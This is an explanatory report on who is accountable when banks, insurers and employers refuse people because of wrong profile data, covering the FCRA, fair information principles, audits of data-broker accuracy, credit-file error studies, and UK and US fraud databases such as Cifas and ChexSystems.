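# Accountability for automated refusals based on wrong consumer profile data, from fraud flags to job screens

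## Consumer profiles, the parties who handle them and the fair information principles

A consumer profile is a set of recorded and inferred information about a person that companies assemble for commercial use. Banks, payment firms, insurers and employers buy profiles, or scores that software computes from them, to help decide whom to serve and whom to hire. Some of these are adverse decisions, in which a company refuses a person, ends a relationship or imposes worse terms.

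Profiles contain mistakes that are hard to trace. A person who gets a refusal deals only with the company that sent it, but the wrong fact may be in the files of a company the person has never heard of, which bought it from someone else. When the person asks who is responsible, each company can blame another, often with some justification. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have worked on this problem for more than fifty years, and their rules still draw on a short list of principles that an American advisory committee wrote in 1973.

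### From a courthouse to a refusal

In the 1960s, Americans complained that credit files recorded lawsuits against them for nonpayment but left out how the suits had ended, according to *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. Such entries were incomplete, though nothing in them was strictly false.

Suppose a furniture shop sues a customer, and a judge dismisses the case because the customer had already paid. The court is the original source of the record. Its clerk knows about the filing and the dismissal and controls the register, but doesn't know who copies it or why. Other sources are more directly involved in the data trade. For example, a lender that reports late payments to a credit bureau, which American law calls a furnisher, knows its customer and chooses what to send.

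A data broker then copies the filing. Brokers collect data about people they have no direct dealings with, and sell that data or products made from it. The broker knows when it copied the entry, how it matched the name to a person and who bought the result. It does not know the customer, and it won't learn of the dismissal unless it checks the court record again. It still has considerable control, because it decides how often to refresh its files, how close a match to require and which buyers to accept.

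The broker sells its data to a vendor, a company that builds or supplies scoring software. This vendor sells banks a score for the risk of opening an account, and the lawsuit is one of many fields it uses. The vendor knows how heavily its model weighs an open suit and can change that weight, but it cannot tell from the field whether the suit is still open. The bank, as the decision-maker, sets the cut-off and can overrule the score, but it may see only a number, not the lawsuit behind it. The customer knows that the judge dismissed the case, which would settle the matter, but controls none of the files.

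Each party in this chain has a valid excuse. The bank relied on the score, the vendor relied on the broker, the broker copied a public record accurately, and the court's register was correct. Looking for whoever made the error therefore doesn't help. It is more useful to ask who could easily have caught it. Here that is probably the broker, by checking for an outcome, or the bank, by asking the customer before refusing.

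In practice, one company often plays several roles in the chain, and data change hands more than once. EPIC notes that credit bureaus sell reports to firms that provide fraud and risk services to other companies. A file that a bureau compiled for lenders can therefore contribute to a fraud flag, a score or label that marks a person, account or transaction as probably fraudulent.

### Declared, observed and predicted attributes

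The facts in a profile come from different sources, and a California lawsuit over hiring software has an example of each kind. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, two job applicants, Kistler and Bhaumik, sue Eightfold AI, which supplies job screens (tools that rank, filter or reject applicants before a final hiring decision).

A declared attribute is something the person has stated, such as the work history on a résumé. An observed attribute is something someone else recorded about the person's conduct or circumstances, such as the court filing against the furniture customer or the applicants' internet and device activity that the plaintiffs allege Eightfold collects. A predicted attribute is a trait that software or an analyst infers. The plaintiffs say Eightfold's product scores each applicant from 0 to 5 on likelihood of success in the job.

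Kistler and Bhaumik also allege that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates and often discard the others before a person reads their applications. The allegations are all unproven, though some come from Eightfold's own marketing, including the statement that its data cover more than a billion people. If they are true, Eightfold does the work of both a broker and a vendor, so an applicant tracing the source of a bad score has one fewer company to find.

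The kind of attribute affects what a person can do about a mistake. An applicant can check a job title against memory and a device log against what happened. They can't check a score of 2 for a job they never held, because nobody will ever learn how they would have done. Errors also spread from one kind of attribute to another. A wrong job title lowers the score, and correcting the title doesn't change the score until somebody runs the software again.

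### The debate in Congress in 1970

These worries predate machine learning. In 1966 a congressional committee held hearings on a proposed federal database. Lauer recounts in *Database Panic* that people were startled to learn that private credit bureaus already used databases to keep the public under surveillance.

Four years later Representative Leonor Sullivan of Missouri presented the House with a compromise bill that included rules on credit reporting. She warned, according to the Congressional Record (1970), that the individual was in danger of "having his life and character reduced to impersonal 'blips' and keypunch holes". She said an unthinking machine could then ruin a person's reputation without cause and leave them unable to get a job, insurance or a mortgage. She was much less troubled by the mistaken refusal of a luxury purchase than by people losing their good name without knowing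 it.

The Senate had attached the credit reporting rules to a House bill on bank records, and negotiators from both chambers, including Sullivan, then revised them. The revised rules became the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), one title of Congress's *Public Law 91-508* (1970). The FCRA governs reports that businesses use for credit, insurance, employment and similar purposes. A company that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply such reports is called a consumer reporting agency. The FCRA gives people rights to learn what an agency holds about them and to dispute it, and it requires the agency to follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate.

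The Congressional Record shows that Sullivan did not get everything she wanted. The House negotiators had proposed that agencies tell every consumer, once, that a file on them existed, but the Senate negotiators refused. The House side did win a requirement that decision-makers immediately give a rejected person the agency's name and address, whereas the Senate's text would have made the person ask in writing. Under this compromise, a person learns of the file from the refusal notice, after the harm is done, and only if the decision-maker sends it.

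She also argued that people should see what the decision-maker would see, except for the names of informants and medical information. If an agency meant to tell an insurer that someone used marijuana, it could not, in her view, satisfy the law by showing that person an entry about "traits of moral laxity". Her argument applies just as well to scores.

### The principles of 1973 and 1980

The FCRA covered one trade, but the Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems studied computer records in both government and business. The US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) set up the committee, which heard more than 100 witnesses and published its findings in 1973 as *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The report concluded that record systems could now affect people far more easily than people could affect the systems. It also found that computers had created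 a class of technical record keepers, not yet called data brokers, who had only remote contact with those who supplied the data and those who used it.

The committee proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice for all automated personal data systems, resting on five principles:

- No organisation may keep a personal data system whose very existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how organisations use it.
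- People must be able to stop an organisation from putting data it obtained for one purpose to another purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
- Any organisation that creates, maintains, uses or disseminates personal records must make sure the data are reliable for their intended use, and must guard against misuse.

The last principle matters most for a chain of companies because its four verbs cover the source, broker, vendor and decision-maker. None of them could meet its own duty by pointing to another.

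The law professor Cate (2006) records in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles* that the five principles became the basis of the Privacy Act of 1974. Congress applied that act to federal agencies but not to private business. A federal commission then studied the private sector and reported in 1977. By Cate's account, the commission wanted companies to take reasonable care in choosing outside firms to collect information for them, and to forward corrections to other organisations in specified circumstances.

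The principles then spread to other countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, wanted to protect privacy without blocking the flow of data across borders. Its *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) recommended eight principles to members: collection limitation, data quality, purpose specification, use limitation, security safeguards, openness, individual participation and accountability. The guidelines make the "data controller" accountable, meaning the party with the power to decide about the contents and use of the data, even where an agent handles it. This works well for a bank and its contractor, but less well for the furniture customer, because the broker and the bank each decide about their own data, and each could plausibly be a controller that answers only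 for its own part.

### The shorter list of 1998

*Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998) was a report to Congress from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. Its chapter on *Fair Information Practice Principles* reduced the earlier codes to five headings: notice, choice, access, integrity and security, and enforcement. The table compares the three texts on the five demands that matter most to someone with a wrong profile.

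| Demand | HEW, 1973 | OECD, 1980 | Landesberg and colleagues, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The full data on request, in a comprehensible form, and the identity of everyone who has used them | The data within a reasonable time, in intelligible form and at no excessive charge; reasons for any refusal | A timely and inexpensive view of the file |
| Correction | A procedure to contest and amend; if the two sides disagree, the person's claim goes out with every later disclosure | Erasure, rectification, completion or amendment after a successful challenge | A simple way to contest, a way for the company to verify, and a means of sending corrections or objections to all recipients |
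| Accuracy | As accurate, complete, timely and pertinent as a fair decision about the person requires | Relevant to the purpose, and as accurate, complete and current as the purpose requires | Reasonable steps, such as reputable sources and cross-checks |
| Redress | Private suits for actual, liquidated and punitive damages, class actions, lawyers' fees, injunctions and criminal penalties | Adequate sanctions and remedies, which each country designs | Repair of the wrong and compensation, through industry schemes, private suits or government action |
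| Accountability | One identified person responsible for each system, and a record of every access and use | The controller answers for compliance | No separate principle |

For the furniture customer, access means seeing the lawsuit entry and learning that the bank's vendor received it. Correction means adding the dismissal to the entry and getting it to the vendor as well as the broker. Accuracy means that the entry should have been complete before the customer complained. Redress covers what the customer lost in the meantime, which correcting the file does not restore. Accountability determines which company has to do all this. Without it, the customer has no specific company to enforce the other four rights against.

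The later list is stronger in at least one respect, because its correction rule would have a company send corrections to all recipients of the data, which the OECD did not spell out. But the test for accuracy shifted from whether the data were good enough for a fair decision about the person, in 1973, to whether the collector had taken reasonable steps, by 1998. A broker that copied a reputable court register could well pass the 1998 test even if its entry remained misleading.

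The FTC's list also left out limits on collection, the duty to state a purpose and keep to it, the requirement that data be relevant, and accountability as a separate principle. It replaced limits on use with choice. Under the OECD text, data gathered for advertising should not be used in a job screen without the person's consent or legal authority. The FTC's 1998 text instead calls for giving people options about secondary uses, and an opt-out is one acceptable form, though people cannot opt out of a broker they have never heard of.

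Landesberg and colleagues, writing for the FTC, were assessing whether websites could regulate themselves. Of the more than 1,400 sites they surveyed, over 85 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent of a random sample of commercial sites gave any notice of what they did with it. Lack of notice was the obvious gap, and a website can at least show a notice to the visitors whose data it takes, whereas a broker that buys records has no visitors to notify.

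Cate thinks the narrowing did damage. The early principles mixed substantive duties, such as data quality, with procedural ones, such as consent, and in his view lawmakers in both the United States and Europe kept mainly the procedural ones. His best example is credit files. The average American file changed four times a day when he wrote, so asking for consent each time would be absurd, and a file from which people could remove whatever they disliked would be useless to lenders. He prefers substantive limits that prevent specific harms. For wrong profile data he seems to be right, at least about consent, because the furniture customer's record is incomplete and no notice or tick-box would have completed it. His criticism is weaker against access and correction, which are also procedural, because they are the customer's only way to get the dismissal into the file.

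European law kept more of the longer list of fair information principles. Purpose limitation, data quality and transparency were central to the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced in 2018. The GDPR covers most organisations that handle personal data, in both business and government. It makes accuracy, purpose limitation and accountability legal duties, and gives people rights to see and correct their data.

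The principles are no longer much in dispute. The OECD left its eight original principles unchanged when it revised its guidelines in 2013, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles*, and Gellman's *Fair Information Practices* (2025) finds that international agreement on the core has held since the late 1970s. Countries differ over whom the principles bind. The United States has never put them into one general federal law and relies on separate statutes, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse notes. An American's right under federal law to see and correct a wrong fact therefore depends on which company holds it and how another company intends to use it.

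## How profiles come to be wrong, and how often

The furniture customer's record was accurate when the broker copied it but later went out of date. Profiles can also be wrong because an accurate record was added to another person's file, a prediction that holds for most people fails for a particular person, or software corrupted data that were correct when they arrived. Distinguishing these errors is useful because a company well placed to notice one may have no way of noticing another.

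### False and outdated records

Some records are false from the start. In 2012 the FTC sued Asset Acceptance, a company that buys unpaid debts and tries to collect them, sometimes after more than ten years. In 2013 Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency had accused the company of sending credit bureaus information it knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, was inaccurate. The case ended in a consent order and a $2.5 million judgment.

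Other records were once correct but have gone out of date. The FTC also sued HireRight, which sells employers background checks on applicants, alleging that it did not take reasonable steps to keep its reports current, such as updating them when criminal records were expunged. HireRight paid a $2.6 million penalty to settle the case.

People shown a false or outdated entry about themselves can usually spot the error at once, and so can any company that checks the entry against its source.

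### True records in the wrong file

Suppose a screening company has a file on a Maria Lopez in Ohio, born on 14 March 1985. A court in Texas convicts another Maria Lopez, with the same birth date, of theft. The court's index gives a name and a birth date but no Social Security number. The company's software looks for a file with the same name and birth date, finds the Ohio woman's, and adds the conviction and the Texas address to it. Later an unpaid Texas phone bill comes in. It matches the Ohio woman's file on name, birth date and address, so it looks like a better match than the conviction did. Each entry in the merged file is accurate for one of the two women, but the file attributes them all to the woman in Ohio.

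People with common names often share a full birth date with a namesake. If 20,000 women share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,300 days, each woman has roughly a two in three chance of sharing hers with at least one of the others. With 200 women, the chance is about 1 percent. The risk of a false match grows if the software also accepts a first initial instead of a first name, or a birth year instead of a full date.

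A stricter matching rule that also requires the same address will leave true records unattached whenever people move. Congress asked the FTC to look into this in 2003. The agency's 2004 report analysed what would happen if the national credit bureaus had to match more points of personal information, according to CDIA's *FTC issues report to Congress on accuracy matching and more* (2004), a notice from the bureaus' trade association. The FTC later alleged in a complaint against HireRight that the company's reports had, in numerous cases, included the wrong person's records.

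Online profiles merge people for a different reason. They often describe a browser or device, which families share. Scott McKinley, who used to evaluate broker data at the audience-measurement company Nielsen, points out in The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers* that a single internet address can represent a whole apartment complex.

The court in Texas cannot discover the mix-up, since its own register is right. The screening company knows how loose its matching rule is and could check a sample of its matches by hand. An employer could compare the middle name and past addresses on the report with those on the application, which takes a few minutes.

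### Predictions that hold only on average

A profile can be wrong even when every record behind it is true and belongs to the right person. For example, a model may have learned, correctly, that people in a district tend to have high incomes, but it will still be wrong about the income of the tenant in the cheapest flat there.

Some predictions of this sort are useful for studying groups but unreliable for individuals. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) discusses a common way to infer a person's race from name and location, which misclassifies a significant share of individuals. Auditors use it to test whether lenders or advertising platforms treat racial groups differently, and they can adjust a group total if they know how often the method errs. The paper shows that when they don't adjust, the error can hide a real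 bias. They can't make the same adjustment for one person, who either has the trait or doesn't.

A vendor can measure how often its model is wrong without knowing which people it is wrong about. A person who has been profiled can refute a guess about a present fact, such as their income, but usually not a prediction about their future conduct, such as the job scores in the Eightfold lawsuit.

Brokers also have a reason to put people in categories on weak evidence, because the more categories a person is in, the more often a broker can sell their data. Arielle Garcia, a former privacy chief at the advertising company UM Worldwide, told The Record that she had seen the same person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic donor.

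### Faults in processing

Software can also introduce errors into accurate data while processing it. QuoteWizard, an American company, collects requests for insurance quotes and sells them to agents. It asks people to choose an income range, but Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* that buyers receive only the top of that range. A person who picked $25,000 to $50,000 would appear to the buyer to earn $50,000. In the HireRight case, the FTC alleged that reports listed the same offence several times, which could make a person with one conviction look like a repeat offender.

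A fault of this kind can affect many people at once. In 2022, for example, a coding error led the credit bureau Equifax to send lenders wrong credit scores. Consumers can't find such a fault by checking their own records, because the records are correct. The company that runs the software can find it by comparing the software's inputs with its outputs. A buyer might notice it by looking at many records together, but probably not from a single one.

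### Audits of marketing profiles

The best-known audit of broker data is Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery*. In late 2016 they took the labels that 19 leading brokers had attached to web browsers in four countries, including the United States. They compared these labels with the age, gender and interests that users of the same browsers had reported in a survey panel. The hit rate is the share of people with a given label who had the attribute. The table compares each average hit rate with the share of the population that has the attribute, which is roughly the hit rate of random selection.

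| Label | Brokers | Average hit rate | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 25 to 54 | 11 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Man | 14 | 42.3% | 50% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 6 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 9 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 10 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in fitness | 8 | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in sport | 14 | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in travel | 16 | 72.8% | 56% |

About three out of four people given the combined label in the first row did not fit it. People usually cite that row as evidence that brokers do worse than chance, which is a little too harsh. For most brokers, the researchers could check only men aged 25 to 44, a smaller group that makes up about 18 percent of internet users by their own population figures, and the brokers did somewhat better than that. The 50 percent benchmark for men has a similar weakness because it comes from the general population.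 In a panel with more women than men, random labels would also score below half. These objections affect only the comparison with chance.

Brokers ranged widely, from 12.3 to 42.4 percent on the combined label, so the average is a poor guide for a buyer judging its own supplier. Shared devices seem to explain some of the error. Labels for men were right 37.2 percent of the time in households with children and 51.4 percent in those without.

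Neumann and colleagues also ran a live campaign in Australia, in which six advertising platforms could choose their own data sources and websites. On average, 59 percent of the ads reached men aged 25 to 54, so careful selection works much better than relying on raw broker labels. The data are ten years old, but Neumann told The Record that many brokers' profiles in 2024 were no better than those he had measured eight years earlier.

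Web browsing provides limited evidence for a profile, so brokers that draw on loyalty cards, voter rolls and vehicle registers might be more accurate. Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested some of these brokers in *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*. At the time, Facebook let advertisers target people in the United States by 507 attributes supplied by brokers such as Acxiom, Experian and Oracle. Facebook showed a targeted ad only to people it had recorded as matching the target, so the researchers placed a separate ad for each attribute, aimed them all at a group of volunteers, and used a browser extension to record which ads each volunteer received. They then asked the volunteers whether the attributes were true of them.

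The 183 people who completed the survey rated 1,432 broker attributes, calling 40.5 percent "not at all accurate" and 40.6 percent completely accurate. Facebook's own inferences were more accurate, with 25.3 percent rated "not at all accurate." Financial attributes, which matter most to lenders, were among the less accurate. Volunteers rejected 47.2 percent of attributes about income, net worth and liquid assets and 56 percent of those about investments, though each of these two figures is based on only about 50 answers and could be off by 13 or 14 points either way. In one of the worst errors, an unemployed student appeared as a top-level executive.

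The study's volunteers thought that about 24 percent of the attributes they called wrong had once been true, for example because they used to have a pet or a young child. More frequent updates would therefore have removed perhaps a quarter of the errors. The share of wrong attributes varied widely from person to person, with a median of around 40 percent. That pattern fits mistaken guesses and the mixing of individual records better than it fits whole files going to the wrong people, which would have left each volunteer's attributes nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

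The 40 percent figure is uncertain. Facebook may have linked some broker files to the wrong accounts, though this is less likely because it matched on phone numbers and email addresses. People also misremember their purchases. Only about 61 percent of the volunteers had any broker attributes, so the ratings come from roughly 110 people. The volunteers were also young. Facebook dropped the broker categories in October 2018, so nobody can repeat the test there.

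Error rates vary with income. For *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski (2022) sent Experian four samples of 8,930 North Carolina voters each and asked it to add its data on them. People in lower-income areas were less likely to be in the database, and those who were in it were more likely to have wrong data. A larger project, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern in five field tests with 15 brokers and attributed it mainly to who is being profiled. An average error rate therefore probably understates the rate for poorer people, who also have less to fall back on after a refusal.

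### Errors in credit files

Credit files are a different product, which lenders use to make decisions about people and which people have had a right to dispute since 1970. The FTC's 2012 study is old but still the natural point of comparison. Its researchers reviewed 2,968 credit reports, about three per person, with 1,001 consumers chosen to resemble the general public. Participants disputed any error that might affect their credit standing. If the bureau changed the report, the researchers counted the error as confirmed, and the scoring company FICO recalculated the score.

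Mithal reports that 262 people (26 percent) found a potentially material error and filed a dispute, and that 206 (21 percent) had their data changed. The score changed for 129 people (13 percent). The correction moved 5 percent of people into a better risk tier, so the error had probably made their loans more expensive. Most changes were small. According to the FTC, about one person in 20 saw their score change by more than 25 points, and one in 250 by more than 100.

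Counting reports instead of people gives a lower error rate from the same data. *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports* puts the share of reports with an error that could change the price of a loan at 2.2 percent. That is about 65 reports, which is roughly consistent with 5 percent of the participants, or about 50 people. The count by person is more useful here because a borrower has three files and doesn't choose which one the lender reads.

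This method can overcount errors, because a bureau may drop a true entry that it can't verify. It can also undercount them, because a bureau may refuse a justified dispute and participants had little reason to dispute errors in their favour. Even so, credit files and marketing profiles differ greatly. About one person in five had a confirmed error in a credit file, whereas more than nine in ten of those with broker attributes in the Facebook study called at least one of them entirely wrong. The standards of proof differ, but hardly enough to explain the whole gap. Credit files consist mostly of account records from companies that know their customers, and the people in them can complain.

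### Purchased leads and inferences from phones

Newer studies look at data closer to the point of sale. A lead is the record of a person who has asked for a quote, usually through a web form, and agents buy leads so they can call these people. Vekaria and colleagues bought 396 health insurance leads from three American platforms. The information in them should be accurate, because the consumers had typed it in themselves, often only minutes before the purchase.

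Some of the lead data was still made up. QuoteWizard's form doesn't ask for height or weight, yet its leads contain both, and about 80 percent of those the researchers bought described a person 65 inches tall who weighed 175 pounds. The researchers also submitted a test profile for a person of 70 inches and 165 pounds, then bought it back for $4. It listed the standard 65 inches and 175 pounds, though the rest of the record was correct. All 200 leads from a second platform, Aged Lead Store, listed 69 inches, 170 pounds and "married".

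These values are placeholders, which software inserts where a field would otherwise be empty. Buyers could mistake them for facts, whereas an empty field would have shown that the platform didn't have the information. The third platform, NextGen Leads, showed much more natural variation. The paper warns that insurers could use placeholders to estimate premiums or risk scores, though it didn't observe any insurer doing so. Three platforms are too few to give an error rate for the whole trade.

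*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current methods can guess facts about people. An app built for the study sent participants' contacts, calendar, location and ten photos, with their permission, to two open language models. The models drew five conclusions about each of 465 American participants, who then rated them. Participants judged 48.8 percent of the conclusions fully accurate, 16.7 percent somewhat accurate, 13.1 percent somewhat inaccurate and 17.8 percent extremely inaccurate.

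Radway and colleagues compare their result with the brokers' 24.4 percent and regard it as a lower bound, since a large company has more data and better models. Both the comparison and the lower bound need some care. A broker's label names a definite sex and age range, but some of the app's conclusions were vague enough to fit many people, such as a "moderate to high income level" in a suburb. The system also drafted many inferences and showed only those it rated most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate, so 48.8 percent is the score for its best guesses. Newer models would very likely do better, but the study doesn't show by how much.

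Wrong assumptions about income were the largest group, at a third of the inaccuracies in the study. They can arise, for example, when a person of modest means lives in a wealthy area. Another 18.7 percent were errors of timing, including facts that were no longer true. In 11.9 percent, the fact was about someone else. One participant said, "My husband has a moderately high income. I do not." The researchers also mention faults in preparing the data, such as software that turned map coordinates into the wrong street address. All four kinds of error occurred in a system built with recent AI. A stronger model should misread fewer documents, but it can't determine one resident's income from a neighbourhood average. The sample contained a much larger share of people on low incomes than the country does, which may have inflated the errors about income.

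### Why advertisers can live with these errors

In Neumann and colleagues' figures, a thousand untargeted video ads cost $11.98 and reach about 265 men aged 25 to 54, or 4.5 cents per man. Targeting raises the price to $18.90, but if 59 percent of the ads reach the right group, the cost falls to 3.2 cents per man. Buying the data makes sense for the advertiser even though 410 of the thousand ads go to the wrong people, who merely see an ad that wasn't meant for them. For cheap banner ads, the data cost more than they save.

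When a company uses a marketing label to refuse people, the label's errors harm the people refused. Suppose 5 percent of a bank's applicants would default, and a marketing label picks out a group in which 15 percent would. That is three times the overall rate, a bigger gain over chance than any in the table above. If the bank turns away everyone with the label, 85 of every 100 people it refuses would have repaid. These 85 are false positives, people the system wrongly flags. If 40 percent of the labels are on the wrong people, who default at the ordinary 5 percent rate, the group's default rate drops to 11 percent, and 89 of every 100 refusals are mistaken.

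All credit decisions rely on averages, and even a score built on perfect records turns away people who would have repaid. Relying on averages therefore can't be the whole objection to using marketing labels. But a lender can test a credit score against the loans it has made, and the score uses records that bear on repayment and that the applicant can dispute. Marketing labels have usually not been tested this way. The harm from wrong refusals also accumulates, unlike the harm from bad advertising. A broker sells the same wrong attribute to many buyers, so a person refused by one company may well encounter the same error at the next.

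### Do marketing data reach these decisions?

Brokers reply that they don't sell marketing data for making decisions about people. U.S. PIRG's *FTC seeks information from data brokers* reports their claim that their files are not used for credit, insurance or employment decisions. Jordan Abbott, the chief privacy officer of Acxiom, told The Record that the company's inferences are "informed guesses" and that he hoped wrong ones would not lead to a denial of benefits or credit. If the brokers are right, the error rates above are mainly a problem for advertisers.

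The FTC tested the claim in 2013. Its staff contacted 45 brokers, according to *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Data Brokers Regarding FCRA Violations*, a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. The staff posed as buyers who wanted information to judge people's creditworthiness, insurance eligibility or suitability for a job. Ten brokers seemed willing to sell without following the FCRA, and the FTC sent them warning letters. The other 35 gave no cause for a letter, so the claim may describe most of the trade fairly well. It is still a poor safeguard if a buyer who is turned away can try a few more brokers.

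A seller also can't promise how its data will be used unless it knows its buyers. None of the three lead platforms in Vekaria and colleagues substantively vetted the researchers or checked why they wanted the data. One of the platforms lets buyers exclude people by medical condition or pregnancy. This counts as marketing, but the people excluded never receive an offer, so the effect on them is similar to a refusal. Justin Sherman, an expert on data brokers, told The Record that insurers regularly buy personal data to inform their prices. He did not document particular cases there, and none of the audits described here traced a particular person's refusal to a wrong marketing attribute. It is unknown how often such errors lead to refusals.

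The reply clearly falls short on fraud prevention. The FTC (2014) studied nine brokers and found that they sell consumer information for fraud prevention as well as for marketing. A phone company that turns down a customer because a broker's product suggests identity theft has made an adverse decision, whatever the product is called. World Privacy Forum's *FTC's Data Broker Report Brings New Facts to Light* calls such products a form of "modern eligibility" and argues that merchants and brokers can too easily keep them outside the FCRA. When the findings were published, an FTC commissioner said that many broker practices fell outside any specific law requiring data to be accurate or giving consumers access to it (FTC, 2014).

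## How fraud flags work and whom they wrongly catch

Banks, phone companies and online shops check most applications and payments for fraud before accepting them, partly with data they buy from bureaus and brokers. Customers usually notice the check only when it stops an application or payment. Loc (2026), in *Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account*, describes a homebuyer in Oxfordshire whose wife held their £37,000 deposit with the digital bank Revolut. Revolut suspended her account for nearly three weeks during what it called a "routine security review".

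### How a payment becomes a flag

Suppose a woman who moved house last month sends £900 to a builder from a new phone. Her bank's fraud system first gathers data about her identity, device, address and behaviour. It checks whether her name, birth date and phone number belong together, and whether anyone has used this phone to access her account or someone else's. It compares her address with the one a data supplier holds. It also looks at the amount, time and payee, and how they differ from her usual payments.

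The system then applies rules and a trained model. A rule is an instruction that somebody wrote, such as to hold any payment above £500 to a new payee from a new phone. Some rules are crude. The credit bureau TransUnion, for example, matched people to a government list of suspected terrorists and criminals by name alone, which led to the Supreme Court case TransUnion v. Ramirez.

A model learns instead from past payments that the bank has labelled honest or fraudulent. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a very simple model could start with 1 to 999 odds of fraud. In this example, new phones are ten times as common among fraudulent payments as among honest ones, new payees are four times as common, and address mismatches five times. If these signals are independent, the model can multiply the starting odds by all three numbers, so the woman's odds become 200 to 999, a probability of about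 17 percent.

However, the address doesn't match only because the data supplier still lists her old home. Without the mismatch, her odds would be 40 to 999, a probability of about 4 percent. If the bank's threshold for holding a payment is 10 percent, it holds hers only because of the outdated address. Real models combine many more fields in more complicated ways, but a wrong field can still push a score over the threshold.

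The bank decides what happens above the threshold. Early Warning Services, an American company that sells fraud data to banks, suggests using its risk signals to decide on holds, initial limits and access to products. More seriously, a bank may block a payment, close an account or add an entry to a database that other companies read. A customer who only gets a low limit may never learn about the flag.

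The labels are a weak point in this process. An honest customer who gives up after a block looks much like a fraudster who gives up. If the bank records both as fraud it has caught, the next version of the model will be trained to treat that honest customer's behavior as fraud.

### How one company's suspicion reaches others

The largest fraud database in the UK is the National Fraud Database. It belongs to Cifas, a not-for-profit body with nearly 800 members in banking, retail, insurance, telecoms and other sectors. A member that suspects a customer of fraud can file an entry, known as a marker, which other members see when that person applies to them. *Locked out*, Lipson's investigation for the consumer group Which?, reports that a marker lasts six years unless someone successfully challenges it. The company that files it doesn't have to tell the customer, who may discover it only after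 other companies have refused them.

Cifas's standard of proof requires a member to have reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a financial crime, and evidence that is "clear, relevant and rigorous". The Financial Ombudsman Service, the UK body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms, cites both requirements in its ruling *DRN-5813514*. A person who received stolen money without knowing it shouldn't have a marker. According to another ombudsman ruling, *DRN-6094969*, Cifas also tells members to treat a marker as a reason for more checks and not for automatic refusal. Lipson finds that many providers are likely to refuse anyway.

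Markers can also stay active after someone is told they have been removed. In one case before the Financial Ombudsman Service, a bank closed a man's account because of a marker he didn't know about. The credit bureau Experian had already told him it had removed the markers in his name, but Cifas said four were still active.

The two main databases in the United States are ChexSystems and Early Warning Services. Banks report closed accounts to ChexSystems, which sells the reports and a score to other banks. Entries can result from unpaid overdraft fees and bounced cheques as well as suspected fraud, so people who were only short of money can be listed alongside criminals. Entries stay for five years, according to a sample report from ChexSystems (2025), and the bank need not remove an accurate entry even if the customer pays. The CFE Fund (2016), a group that works on access to banking, found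 that over 80 percent of US banks used such reports when deciding on new accounts.

Seven large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, own Early Warning Services, according to *Early Warning Services, LLC* by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. More than 2,500 institutions contribute to the company's database, according to its product page, *Deposit Chek*. Crowdfund Insider's *Early Warning Services Introduces Certos to Address Rising Fraud* calls the arrangement "give-to-get", meaning that banks contribute data to receive it. An older directory entry, About Fraud's *Early Warning*, lists 693 million scored deposit accounts in the database. Most of those entries are presumably harmless, since the database covers ordinary accounts as well as suspicious ones.

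### Entries and complaints

Cifas members filed more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). The number of people accused is smaller, because about 242,000 of the cases were identity fraud and 78,000 were account takeovers, in which criminals use someone else's details. Most accusations against customers are in a category called misuse of facility, where the member suspects the genuine account holder. Members filed more than 106,000 of these cases, 43 percent more than in 2024.

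Many of these concern money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts, sometimes without realising it. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, up 69 percent on a year earlier. The person was under 30 in 57 percent of these cases and under 21 in 17 percent. A marker that lasts six years could therefore cover much of someone's early working life.

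Nobody has published a reliable error rate for these markers. Lipson found that the ombudsman received at least 1,155 complaints mentioning Cifas in 2022–23 and was upholding 31 percent of them. Cifas replied that overturned cases were very few compared with the 409,000 its members recorded in 2022.

That comparison is too favourable to Cifas, because most of its cases involve no accusation against the customer. If the ombudsman upheld about 360 complaints, that is 0.1 percent of all cases but 0.5 percent of the 70,000 misuse markers that members added in a year. The real error rate is probably higher than 0.5 percent, since people can't complain about a marker they don't know about, but probably well below 31 percent, since people with a good case are more likely to complain.

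Wrong markers can go unnoticed for years. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6003168*, a customer complained in August 2025 about a marker that the financial firm Think Money had filed in 2022. The firm admitted its mistake, deleted the marker and offered £100, later £150. In *DRN-5946650*, Rippengale (2025) ordered Santander to remove a marker that had made it harder for a man to remortgage, and to pay him £200.

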